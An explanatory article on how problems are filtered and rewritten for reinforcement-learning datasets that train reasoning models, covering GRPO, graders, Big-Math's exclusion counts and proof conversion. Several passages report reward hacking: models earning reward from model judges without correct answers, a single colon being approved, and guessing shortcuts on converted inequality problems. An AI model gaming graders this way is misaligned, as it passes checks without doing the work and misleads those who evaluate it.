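# Filtering rules that decide which problems enter reinforcement-learning datasets for reasoning models

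## How a set of problems becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers use it mainly to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open family of language models. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making the approach popular.

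The method needs a training suite, which is a set of problems with a means of grading them. Curators usually make one by cutting down a much larger collection. They drop or rewrite problems that have no single checkable answer, and discard those that a model solves too easily or cannot solve at all. This can remove most of the collection. The French company Mistral reports in *Magistral* (2025), on its first reasoning model, that it started with about 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000.

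Published rules largely show what kinds of problems these steps exclude. It is harder to tell whether the exclusion matters for the trained model. Practice on problems with short numerical answers may build habits that carry over to proofs or to vague everyday requests, in which case the exclusion matters little, but the habits may not carry over.

### One problem, eight attempts

For example, a problem might read, "A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59 pencils. How many are left?" The training suite stores the problem with its reference answer, 25. The prompt contains the problem and an instruction, commonly to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that frames text. The box lets a program find the answer without interpreting the working.

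The model now produces several rollouts, which are complete attempts at the problem. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Suppose there are eight. Two end with 25 in the box. Three end with 143 because the model added 59 instead of subtracting it, and two end with 35 after a slip in the subtraction. The last one hits the length limit before it reaches a box.

A program extracts the contents of each box and compares them with the reference answer. The two rollouts that end in 25 receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0. The model's pass rate on this problem is the share of rollouts that are correct, here 2 out of 8, or 25%. Curators also use the pass rate to choose problems.

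In this basic form, the reward does not depend on the working. A rollout that reaches 25 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a decision about what to reward, and that if the designer wants valid reasoning, accepting a right answer with flawed steps counts as a grading error.

The last step is to update the model. A rollout is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns each token a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in rewarded rollouts become more probable in that context and those in the other rollouts less probable. The cycle then repeats with new problems. The main run that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes had 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition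 with integer answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### From rewards to an update

That run used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that many later projects have adopted or modified. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the update can favour responses that did better than expected. GRPO does without the extra network and takes the average of the group as the expectation. Write μ for the mean of the rewards in one group and σ for their standard deviation. Rollout number i, with reward rᵢ, then has the advantage

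$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In the pencil example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Positive advantages raise a token's probability, negative ones lower it, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can go. If all eight rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem at that step, which is the main reason for filtering by pass rate.

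The size of the reward may not matter much. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same as they would be with 1 and 0. Mistral splits the reward instead, giving 0.1 for following the required format and a further 0.9 for a correct answer.

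The division by the standard deviation is in dispute. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, since rewards vary little within those groups. When one rollout in eight succeeds, dividing roughly triples the successful rollout's advantage, from 0.875 to about 2.65. When four in eight succeed, it only doubles the advantage, from 0.5 to 1. The paper proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), both versions have the same endpoint, with every problem solved, but distribute the training pressure differently on the way there. The same set of problems can therefore affect a model somewhat differently depending on the algorithm.

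### What each kind of grader needs from a problem

The simplest grader is a rule-based verifier, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer by fixed rules. Mistral's version first rewrites both answers in a standard form, so that different ways of typing the same expression match. For programming problems, tests replace the reference answer. A rule-based verifier uses little compute and is hard to exploit, but it works only on problems that have one final answer, already recorded in a form the rules can parse.

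*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs of this type on four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They typically failed to match equivalent answers written differently, such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". When a program rejects a correct rollout, the rollout gets a reward of 0 and the update pushes the model away from it. Curators therefore have a reason not only to exclude essays and proofs, but also to prefer problems with the plainest possible answers, ideally integers.

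A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether a final answer matches the reference answer. It can handle units, synonyms and unusual notation, so the answer's form can be less strict, but it still needs a reference answer. Huang and colleagues tried a hybrid in which a small model rechecked only the answers that the rules had rejected, and the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. Model-based verifiers are vulnerable to reward hacking, where the model in training finds outputs that earn reward without being correct. This happened during training with some of the verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested, and Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which language models acting as judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

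Reward models score a whole response without needing a reference answer. Developers train them on preferences from humans or from another model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Where and What to Reward?* that this makes them usable in any domain the reward model covers, including open-ended prompts, which have many acceptable responses, such as requests for a cover letter or advice on a difficult conversation. Reward models are also prone to reward hacking, and the risk grows with longer training, so DeepSeek used them for general prompts during only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning.

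The choice of grader rules out many problems before anyone writes a filter. A dataset for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) excludes a request for a cover letter, however good the prompt, because a verifier can't grade the result. Companies can and do train on both kinds of material, using a verifier for one and a reward model for the other, so problems missing from the verifiable part may still be covered elsewhere in training.

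### The stages of curation

Published pipelines differ, but most of them contain some version of the following steps, often in this order.

1. Collecting. Curators pool problems from competitions, exams, websites and earlier datasets. For the model Beam, the developers gathered several million tasks from open repositories, commercial vendors and their own generators, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).
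2. Removing duplicates and test-set overlap. A repeated problem counts for more than it should, and a problem that also appears in a benchmark can inflate the model's score there. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, audited sixteen open mathematics collections with 1,673,514 items between them and found that curators screen for overlap routinely but rarely evaluate the matching rule they rely on.
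3. Filtering by answer format. Here curators drop problems because of the form of the question or answer. Proofs are the standard case; DeepSeek left them out because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. Mistral dropped multi-part problems as well.
4. Conversion. Some problems survive in a rewritten form, with a short checkable answer that they did not have before. For DAPO, a language model altered questions so that an answer of the form (a + √b)/c became the integer a + b + c.
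5. Filtering by pass rate. A model attempts each remaining problem, often 8 or 16 times, and curators keep the problems whose pass rate falls within a chosen range.

Mistral's format stage cut the collection from 699,000 problems to 501,000, and its difficulty stage then removed 92% of those, leaving 38,000. The 198,000 problems removed at the format stage included incomplete problems and problems with unreliable answers, as well as proofs and multi-part questions.

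The rules behind these steps vary a lot, for example in how they treat multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess the right option. DeepSeek kept 22,000 of them in science subjects, Mistral rewrote them as questions without options, and *Youtu-VL* (2026), a paper on a vision-language model, removed them.

Projects also use pass rates in different ways. The medical project *Sage-Med* (2026) prioritizes problems that its model solves two to six times out of eight. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) removes problems with a perfect pass rate and keeps a reduced number of those with a pass rate of zero. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) uses the pass rate over five attempts to balance easy and hard problems in the final sample.

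The order of the filtering steps also matters, mostly because some reference answers are wrong. If the stored answer to the pencil problem were 26, a competent model would fail it every time, and the zero pass rate would make the problem look extremely hard. The Sage-Med team therefore validates reference answers before it measures difficulty. For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, one language model solved each problem and another compared the result with the answer key. A single attempt confirmed about 80% of the keys, and four more attempts at the remainder confirmed another 8% of the dataset. This kind of check is biased against problems the solving model cannot solve, since their keys stay unconfirmed even when they are correct.

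A problem's pass rate also depends on which model attempts it. The Beam developers define difficulty relative to the model being trained, and the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the data again between major training stages, using the latest version of the model. When curators filter an open dataset only once, with one model, everyone who later downloads it gets a selection of problems that reflects that model's abilities.

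What is known in detail about how problems are excluded comes from open datasets. These usually come with a description of their sources and rules, and often with the problems themselves, as with the 17,000 that the DAPO team released. Frontier companies mostly do not document their own problem sets, and *DAPO* reported in 2025 that key technical details of leading reasoning models were concealed. Some company reports give partial information, such as DeepSeek's counts of problems by subject and answer type. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that open-source tasks needed extensive filtering for quality and difficulty before they were useful for a strong model, which suggests that private problem sets need similar filtering. Still, applying what is known from open datasets to the largest commercial models takes some guesswork.

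## What published pipelines say they remove

*BIG-MATH* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of answer-format filtering. Its dataset, Big-Math, contains about 251,000 mathematics problems, cut down from 643,374 pooled from nine open sources. The paper describes the pattern or prompt behind each filter and reports how many problems it matched. Most other projects give little more than a list of rules.

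### Big-Math's requirements and filters

Big-Math includes only problems that have a single correct answer a program can check reliably, are hard to solve by guessing, and have a closed-form answer, such as a number or a formula. The last requirement rules out proofs. Albalak and colleagues call problems that are hard to guess "open-ended", but these are ordinary exercises without multiple-choice options.

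For most of the unwanted problem types, the curators built two filters. One used regular expressions, which are search patterns for particular character sequences. To find multiple-choice questions, the curators first deleted strings such as "rectangle ABCD" that would cause a false match, then searched for the letters A to D or the numbers 1 to 4 in order. To find multi-part questions, they searched for Roman numerals, numbers in brackets and similar signs of a list. To find proofs, they searched for only two phrases, "prove that" and "a proof".

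The other filter was Llama-3.1-70B, a language model prompted with a yes-or-no question about each problem, such as whether it required a proof. The curators checked 100 problems the model had flagged and 100 it had passed, added difficult mistakes to the prompt as examples, and repeated this until the filter caught over 98% of the problems it was meant to catch. They preferred losing some good problems to letting bad ones through, and they describe the result as stricter than necessary.

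The two filters together matched these numbers of problems, with shares of the original pool:

- 117,018 multiple-choice questions (18%)
- 87,984 multi-part questions (14%)
- 40,509 proofs (6%)
- 5,375 yes/no questions (0.8%)
- 949 true/false questions (0.1%)

One problem can match several filters, so adding these counts would overstate the total. Together, the problems matched by the filters and the 27,952 near-duplicates make up 233,907 distinct problems.

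Some of the counts are more trustworthy than others. The patterns flagged 29,502 proofs and the language model 40,413, so relying on the two phrases alone would have missed about 11,000 of the problems in the final count. For yes/no questions, the patterns flagged 5,357, while the model flagged only 172 and found none in seven of the nine sources. One of the patterns searched the last line of a question for words such as "is", "do" and "can", which also appear in many questions that need a full answer. The patterns may also have flagged too many multi-part questions. In Orca-Math, a source of short word problems, they flagged 16,345 and the model 2,298. Many of the 16,345 may be ordinary problems that happen to contain numbered items.

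### Which sources lost the most

Big-Math kept some problems that matched its filters. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has 7,999 matches, although Albalak and colleagues list only 7,473 problems from it in the pool, and Big-Math kept 3,254 of those. Near-duplicates probably explain much of this, since one copy of a duplicated problem can stay. The totals before and after filtering show more reliably what was removed. The table leaves out 47,010 multiple-choice questions that the curators rewrote without answer options and put back.

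| Source | Kind of problem | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition problems with short answers | 12,000 | 9,257 | 77% |
| HARP | US competitions, short-answer subset | 4,780 | 2,996 | 63% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad-level problems with checked solutions | 4,428 | 2,478 | 56% |
| Orca-Math | synthetic word problems | 153,314 | 83,215 | 54% |
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 7,473 | 3,254 | 44% |
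| cn_k12 | Chinese school exams | 276,554 | 63,609 | 23% |
| olympiads | international competitions | 150,563 | 33,485 | 22% |
| aops_forum | posts on a competition forum | 30,192 | 5,740 | 19% |
| amc_aime | US competitions | 4,070 | 78 | 2% |
| Total | | 643,374 | 204,112 | 32% |

Filtering changed the mix of problems as well as the size of the pool. Orca-Math, a set of problems generated by a language model, made up 24% of the pool before filtering and 41% after. The olympiad source fell from 23% to 16%, and the forum from 4.7% to 2.8%. Training on the filtered pool would therefore involve proportionally more one-answer word problems and fewer competition problems.

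Question format explains part of the difference. About 20% of the olympiad problems and 15% of the forum problems matched the proof filter, compared with five problems in all of Orca-Math. Of the Chinese exam questions, 35% were multiple-choice. Filtering removed nearly all of the tiny amc_aime source, mainly because 73% of it was multiple-choice, although 1,878 of its problems were added back in rewritten form.

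But format and near-duplicate filters can't account for most of the losses. The olympiad source lost 117,078 problems, and only 53,102 of its problems matched any of these filters, so at least 55% of its losses must have another cause. The figure is at least 68% for the forum and 62% for Orca-Math.

The curators removed much of the rest at an earlier stage. They removed near-duplicates within the larger sources. They also dropped problems from NuminaMath, which supplied most of the pool, if the written solution did not contain exactly one boxed answer. These and a few smaller steps cut the pool to 463,426 problems. Later, the curators discarded problems that neither a small nor a large Llama model could solve in repeated attempts. They exempted MATH, GSM8K, HARP and Omni-MATH from that test because their answers were already extracted, so the high survival rates near the top of the table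 partly reflect lighter filtering.

The boxed-answer rule probably removed some proofs and multi-part questions too. The forum posts in NuminaMath were selected because they contained either a boxed answer or a black square, a common sign for the end of a proof. A post with only the square would fail the boxed-answer rule before reaching the proof filter. A two-part question with two boxed answers would also fail. If the filter counts describe the pool that remained after this step, the original collection contained more than 40,509 proofs.

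### Rules in other mathematics datasets

Similar exclusions appear in other projects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, describe two models from the chip company NVIDIA and a set of about 49,000 mathematics problems. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MIROMIND-M1*, reduced about a million candidates to 62,118. *SRPO* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, covers both mathematics and code. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), also from NVIDIA, differs in that its exclusions apply to mathematics data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Its reinforcement learning used a more permissive grader.

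| Kind of problem | Albalak and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *SRPO* | *Llama-Nemotron* (supervised data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Multiple-choice | dropped, many rewritten | dropped | no rule given | some kept | dropped |
| Yes/no or true/false | dropped | true/false dropped | no rule given | no rule given | yes/no dropped |
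| Several sub-questions | dropped | dropped | no rule given | dropped | no rule given |
| Needs a figure or other missing material | dropped if it has figure code (HARP only) or a link | dropped if it refers to a figure | no rule given | dropped if it needs an image or table | dropped if context is missing |
| Long answers | closed form required | dropped if overly long or complex | dropped above 20 characters | no rule given | no rule given |
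| Not in English | dropped | dropped | dropped | no rule given | no rule given |

A project listed as "No rule given" may still have removed such problems without reporting the rule, or the problems may already have been missing from its source data. Li and colleagues, for example, took 50,000 of their candidates from Big-Math and 17,000 from the DAPO dataset, both of which had already gone through filtering and rewriting.

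Datasets often inherit exclusions from their sources. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which trains models to judge how likely they are to be right, uses a version of Big-Math that someone had filtered again to keep only problems whose answers a popular checking program could read. Each new dataset can add exclusions to those it inherits, and the published list usually covers only the latest round of filtering.

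### Why curators exclude proofs

All five projects drop proofs, and the reasons they give concern grading. Albalak and colleagues note that a proof can have many correct versions and that there is no clear way to quickly check one written in ordinary language. A curator could translate the proof into a formal language that a computer can check, but the translation might introduce errors. They leave proofs and multi-part questions for a future version of the dataset.

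A rule-based verifier may reject a valid proof. Li and colleagues say that wrong grades like this can make training unstable and sometimes cause the model to collapse.

These reasons are practical and depend on the tools available, and they don't imply that proofs are bad training material. A better grader would weaken the case for excluding proofs, and *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trains a small model to write olympiad proofs, works from that assumption. Its training suite has about 5,000 proof problems, with rubrics (written marking criteria) instead of a single final answer. The problems come from competition archives and the same forum from which Big-Math kept 19%. They also needed filtering, because the sources contained incomplete reasoning and formatting errors.

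### Why they exclude questions with few possible answers

The objection to multiple-choice questions is that a model can guess the answer. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so about two guesses in a group of eight would earn the reward even if the reasoning was faulty. Yes/no questions are worse because half of random guesses are right.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions* adds that a yes/no question in mathematics often needs a proof to show that the model understands it. For example, a student who is asked whether an equation has integer solutions and answers only "no" has done very little, because the work is in showing why. A verifier that checks only the final answer can't detect whether the model has done that work.

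The same project removes these questions by checking whether the stored answer is "yes", "no", "true", "false" or a single letter from a to d. This check takes little compute and catches most cases, but it would also remove an algebra problem whose correct answer is the variable *a*.

*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) tests for guessing directly. Small models try each problem eight times without writing out any reasoning, and the curators remove it if any of the attempts is correct. The paper credits this idea to the developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test needs no information about a question's format, but it would remove most multiple-choice questions anyway. The chance that at least one of eight random guesses is right is

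$$1 - (3/4)^8 \approx 90\%$$

for four options, and over 99% for a yes/no question. It also removes problems with no options at all if the answer is easy to guess, such as 0 or 1, or if the models remember it.

Not every pipeline removes multiple-choice questions. *SRPO* gives a partial reward of 0.2 when a model selects only one of several correct options, so its training data must include some. Questions with several correct options are harder to guess than those with only one, which may be part of why *SRPO* keeps them, but the project does not explain the choice.

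### Why they exclude multi-part and incomplete questions

Multi-part questions raise the problem of partial credit. If a model gets two of three parts right, it is unclear whether it should receive the full reward, two-thirds of it or nothing. Albalak and colleagues say there are surely ways to handle this but regard it as an open research question. They could have split each question into separate problems, although later parts often depend on earlier ones.

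A text-only model can solve a problem that refers to a missing figure or table only by luck. Albalak and colleagues removed 625 problems from HARP, 13% of that source, because they contained code for drawing a diagram. A model might be able to work from the code, since it specifies the diagram, but Albalak and colleagues say it is unclear whether training on such problems would help. They also removed every problem with a web link, even though some links only credit the source and are not needed to solve the problem.

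The language rule has less to do with grading. Li and colleagues restrict their data to English because they did not study multilingual training, and Albalak and colleagues do so because they focus on English-only models. In Big-Math, the filter found only 101 problems that were not in English. However, the Chinese exam questions in the pool had already come through NuminaMath, so the low count is weak evidence of how much non-English mathematics exists.

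### Why they limit the form of the answer

The 20-character limit used by Li and colleagues removes answers written as sentences. Their verifier compares such answers by exact string matching, so it can mark a correct answer wrong over a small difference in wording. For example, "The limit does not exist" is a valid answer to a calculus question, but it has 24 characters and would fail the rule.

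A stricter rule accepts only integers. The developers of a 14-billion-parameter model that runs Python code while solving problems adopted it because checking whether two algebraic expressions are equal is difficult. In their example, common verifiers failed to recognise that

$$(a+b)(b+c)(c+a) \quad \text{and} \quad (a+c)(c+b)(b+a)$$

are the same. The factors are identical, and only the order of the factors and the letters within them differs. The developers started with over 100,000 candidates, including the 17,000 in the DAPO dataset, and ended with 42,000. Besides the sentence about limits, they removed answers that combine several quantities, such as a perimeter and an area.

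The integer rule removes a lot of ordinary mathematics. Big-Math illustrates its five most common subject areas with one problem each, and the answers are 81.00, 8/5, 2√3, 1/3 and 1, three of which are not integers. Probabilities are nearly always fractions, and many geometry answers contain a square root. Unless problems were rewritten to have integer answers, an integer-only training set would contain far fewer probability and geometry problems, and fewer problems that ask for a formula.

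Some rules filter questions by their wording. *Prefix Sliding* removes questions containing any of a set of words that includes "How" and "Explain", because such questions may not have an objectively checkable answer. This makes sense for "Explain", but "How" appears both in open-ended questions like "How do vaccines work?" and in questions with a definite answer, like "How many pencils are left?" Applied literally, the rule removes any word problem containing "how many" or "how much", even if the answer is a single integer.

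Chen and colleagues also filter problems by solution length. They had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem up to eight times and discarded those it could solve in fewer than 2,000 tokens, reasoning that these do not need extensive reasoning. They kept only some of the problems that took between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. This rule removes quickly solved problems even when their answers can be fully checked. The developers of *Llama-Nemotron* also excluded easy problems, but by source. They collected problems from a mathematics forum and left out the "Middle School Math" section after early experiments suggested that it was too easy to be useful.

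### Code problems

For code, a grader runs the program on a set of inputs and checks the outputs. Two programs that work in completely different ways can both pass, but this method requires a problem with predictable output and a safe environment to run the program in.

Chen and colleagues collected problems from competitive programming websites. They dropped problems that have several valid outputs or require the program to exchange messages with a judge, because a simple comparison with the expected output would reject correct solutions. They also dropped problems that depend on a website's own code template. After further checks for difficulty and duplicates, 8,520 problems remained, compared with their 49,000 in mathematics.

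*SRPO* excludes code problems that depend on a particular software environment, read or write files, or use a network, on the grounds that they may be difficult to verify or impossible for the model to solve. This rules out a large part of everyday programming, such as writing a script that renames a folder of photographs or a program that downloads weather data. The remaining problems are mostly self-contained algorithmic tasks, where the program receives some text or numbers and returns a result.

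These exclusions come from the limits of the testing environment, so a project with a better environment could keep more problems. Checking time is also a consideration. Chen and colleagues report that checking 1,024 responses took about 552 seconds for code and 3.9 seconds for mathematics, both run in parallel on 64 processes. A problem that needs its own database or web server would presumably take even longer.

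A code problem also needs good tests, because a faulty program can pass weak ones and earn a reward. Chen and colleagues therefore selected tests that cover unusual and extreme inputs. Programming websites often keep their full tests private, so DeepSeek had a language model write test generators for 7,655 problems from two such sites while preparing examples for an early, supervised stage of training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers used known correct solutions to discard invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed flaws in known incorrect solutions. This method can make an otherwise ungradable problem usable, but only if both correct and incorrect solutions are available. Competition websites have many of both, while a one-off request from a user typically has neither.

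### Science, finance and images

Outside mathematics and code, it is harder to tell from a question's wording whether its answer can be checked. In *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to decide this for finance questions. It accepts numerical calculations, multiple-choice questions and anything else whose answer a short program can check, and rejects open-ended analysis. For instance, it would accept a question about a bond's yield but probably reject one about whether a retired couple should buy the bond.

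The finance team argues that accurate rewards on a narrow set of tasks are better than unreliable rewards on a broad one, because a poor grader may reward a response for sounding like the reference answer. The team also considers multiple-choice questions good material, while most of the mathematics projects consider them a hazard because a model can guess the right answer. Whether a question counts as suitable therefore depends partly on which grading error worries the curators most.

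On held-out examples, 98% of the questions the classifier accepted were labeled verifiable, and it accepted 92% of all verifiable questions. It therefore rejects about one verifiable question in twelve, along with the open-ended questions it is designed to reject. Hayrapetyan and colleagues do not report how many questions the classifier removed from their data.

A separate classifier rejects questions with missing context, such as a reference to a table that is not there. At the chosen threshold, it removed 49% of the remaining questions in a set mined from general reasoning data, 70% in a set of finance instructions and 38% in a set generated from textbooks. These sets were mainly for supervised training. The filter is meant to keep a model from learning to invent the missing information, but it also means the model gets no practice at pointing out that something is missing.

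For the instruction set, the curators then raised the threshold for relevance to finance, which left 11,809 examples. Of these, they kept the 4,475 conversations that a program could parse and that had only one exchange, which excluded follow-up questions.

Pipelines for datasets with images use similar filters. *Vero* (2026), an open project on visual reasoning, assembled 600,000 examples from 59 datasets. The project inspected about 50 examples from each candidate dataset and required every question to have one verifiable answer in a format its graders could handle. A language model then removed individual questions that were ambiguous, unrelated to the image or impossible to verify. In most categories, the project also excluded answers with several values, expressions that could not be simplified to a standard form, and descriptions that a grader would have to compare by meaning.

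*Vero* exempts image captioning and instruction following from its usual strict filtering rule and grades them more loosely, with graders specific to those tasks. A caption can be good in many different ways, so the usual rule would have excluded nearly all captions.

The answer-key check in *Aryabhata 2* also filters science questions. After the first two rounds, the developers gave the remaining questions sixteen more attempts. This confirmed another 4% of the dataset, while about 8% never passed.

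### Datasets that keep more

A project with a more flexible grader can relax several of these rules. In the reinforcement learning stage of *Llama-Nemotron*, a language model judged whether each response matched the reference answer, so that answer could be a number, a sentence or a whole paragraph. The 20-character limit would have no purpose there, though problems still needed a reference answer.

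*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their reinforcement learning dataset has roughly 100,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Programs grade the tasks that have checkable results, and a language model grades others.

DeepSeek used reward models to grade general prompts, including 66,000 questions on helpfulness, in areas such as creative writing, editing and role-play, and 12,000 on avoiding harm. Between its two stages of reinforcement learning, it also trained the model on about 800,000 worked examples, roughly 178,000 of them general. The first stage used only problems that fixed rules could grade, but the worked examples also included reasoning problems that needed a language model as judge.

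This general material does not fully make up for what answer-format filters remove, because neither worked examples nor reward model scores let the model try a problem repeatedly and reliably learn which attempts were correct.

Even projects that use real conversations filter them. For supervised training, *Olmo 3* sorted user prompts by topic and removed or reduced some groups, such as requests to generate images, which the model can't do, and excess simple greetings. The paper reports that this improved the model's behaviour, based on an informal check with a small internal set of test questions. These filters fit the data to the model's intended use, so they would make sense even with a perfect grader.

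### What the documents leave out

Curators publish what they meant to remove, and sometimes how much, but they rarely describe the removed problems. Albalak and colleagues report 40,509 matches for proofs without a breakdown by subject or difficulty. Whether the proof filter removed mostly geometry or mostly number theory, for instance, would affect which skills the surviving problems exercise. Albalak and colleagues classify the surviving problems by subject but don't give the same figures for the original pool, so a reader can't tell which subjects shrank.

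Other projects give even less detail. Li and colleagues report that their filters removed 94% of the candidates, a total that covers proofs, long answers, duplicates, non-English problems, and problems that were too easy or too hard. *SRPO* lists its exclusions but not how many problems each one removed. Readers therefore cannot compare the projects by the share of problems a given rule removed, even when the rules look identical.

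The filters can also flag the wrong problems. Albalak and colleagues aimed for a precision of at least 90%, meaning that at least nine in ten flagged problems were of the unwanted type. A multiple-choice filter that only just met that target would have wrongly flagged around 11,700 problems. The curators estimated precision by inspecting samples themselves, so borderline cases depend on their judgement. For example, a question that asks for a value and a short justification could reasonably count as a calculation, a proof or a multi-part question.

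Some of this information is recoverable. Big-Math's sources are public and the curators released their filtering code, so another team could rerun the filters and read the rejected problems. Hayrapetyan and colleagues released two pools totaling about 1.4 million finance questions, along with each question's scores for relevance, missing context and verifiability. Anyone can sort the questions by score and read those below a chosen threshold.

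## Rewriting proofs, multiple-choice items and expressions as checkable answers

Curators can convert a problem that a program can't grade into one with a short checkable answer instead of dropping it. The new version may test less than the original, and how much less depends on the kind of problem. A problem whose answer was an expression still requires nearly all of the original calculation after conversion, but a model can often answer a converted proof problem by trying a few numbers.

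### Turning proofs into questions with answers

*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of 540,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum, where people discuss competition mathematics. About 260,000 of the problems, or 48%, were converted from proofs.

A language model extracted problems from 620,000 forum discussions and sorted them by type. The curators discarded multiple-choice questions, yes/no questions and invalid problems. They instructed the model to rewrite each proof problem as an equivalent one that was at least as difficult and had a number or expression as its answer.

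The instructions included two examples, and both are faulty. One starts from an olympiad problem, which is to prove that two equations in x, y and z have no solution in integers. The rewritten version asks for the sum of all possible values of x and does not mention integers. The first equation factorises as

$$(x^3+1)(x^3+y) = 147^{157}$$

so every real number x except −1 belongs to some solution, and the sum does not exist. If x, y and z must be integers, there are no solutions to add up.

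The other example concerns triangles whose corners have integer coordinates and lie on the parabola y = x². The original task is to prove that for every n, some such triangle has an area of (2ⁿm)², where m is odd. The rewritten version drops m and places the corners at (0, 0), (b, b²) and (c, c²), with 0 < b < c. The task is now to find the smallest c that gives an area of (2⁴)², or 256. The area of such a triangle is bc(c − b)/2, so bc(c − b) must equal 512, a power of 2. Then b, c and c − b must all be powers of 2, which is possible only if c = 2b. This gives 2b³ = 512, which no integer b satisfies, so the problem has no answer. With 2³ in place of 2⁴, the answer would have been c = 8.

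The pipeline had little chance of catching bad conversions, though two bad examples don't prove that most of the 260,000 are bad. The check for invalid problems came before the rewriting, and the model running it was instructed not to consider whether a problem had a solution. The only later step in preparing the problems removed questions that resembled benchmark items.

Converted proofs also lack a human-written answer. Moshkov and colleagues had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, attempt each problem up to 32 times and used the most common final answer as the reference answer. They did the same for 90,000 other problems whose answers they could not find in the forum, so models supplied the reference answers for about 65% of the dataset. The method works well if the models are usually right and their mistakes differ. If they mostly make the same mistake, that wrong answer becomes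 the reference answer. A problem with no correct answer, like the one about the triangle, would still get a reference answer.

The dataset was used for supervised fine-tuning, so these reference answers were used to select worked solutions, not as rewards. Reusing the problems for reinforcement learning would reward models for agreeing with the earlier models' most common answer.

It is unclear whether the converted proofs helped. Moshkov and colleagues left them out of the training data for their competition-winning model, which solved 34 of 50 problems, and do not explain why. They trained their later 14-billion-parameter model on the converted proofs, and it scored higher on the 2025 AIME (63.0% against 57.9%), but its training differed in several other ways.

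### What a converted inequality still tests

Inequalities are relatively easy to convert. For example, a textbook might ask for a proof that

$$a^2+b^2+c^2 \ge ab+bc+ca$$

for all real numbers a, b and c. A standard proof doubles both sides and rearranges them into (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)² ≥ 0, which is true because squares are never negative. The converted problem could be, "Find the largest k such that a² + b² + c² ≥ k(ab + bc + ca) for all real a, b and c." The answer is 1.

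Setting a = b = c = 1 gives 3 ≥ 3k, so k can't be greater than 1. A complete solution must also show that k = 1 works for all values of a, b and c, which was the original textbook problem. But a verifier checks only the final answer, so a model that tries a = b = c, guesses that 1 is correct and stops receives the full reward without doing any of the original problem.

Conversion can also make a problem harder. For example, proving that a² + 1 ≥ a can become finding the largest k for which a² + 1 ≥ ka always holds. That k is 2, so the solver has to find a stronger inequality than the one in the original problem.

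In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) built the IneqMath dataset from conversions like these. Language models rewrote proofs from two advanced textbooks, and human experts reviewed and corrected the results. Half of the 1,252 training problems require finding the best constant in an inequality, and the other half require choosing the relation between two expressions from options such as ≤, ≥ and =.

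Sheng and colleagues say that the converted problems preserve the core reasoning of the originals. That is true if the model writes out a full solution, but shortcuts are available in their own examples. One training problem asks for the largest C such that

$$\sqrt{x^2+(1-y)^2}+\sqrt{y^2+(1-z)^2}+\sqrt{z^2+(1-x)^2} \ge C$$

for all real x, y and z. The published solution uses a theorem called Minkowski's inequality to reach 3√2/2. Setting all three variables to ½ gives the same number with no theorem. Relation problems can be easier still. To compare a + b with 2√(ab) for positive numbers, a model can try a = b = 1, which gives equality, and then a = 1 and b = 4, which gives 5 and 4. The natural guess is ≥, and it is correct.

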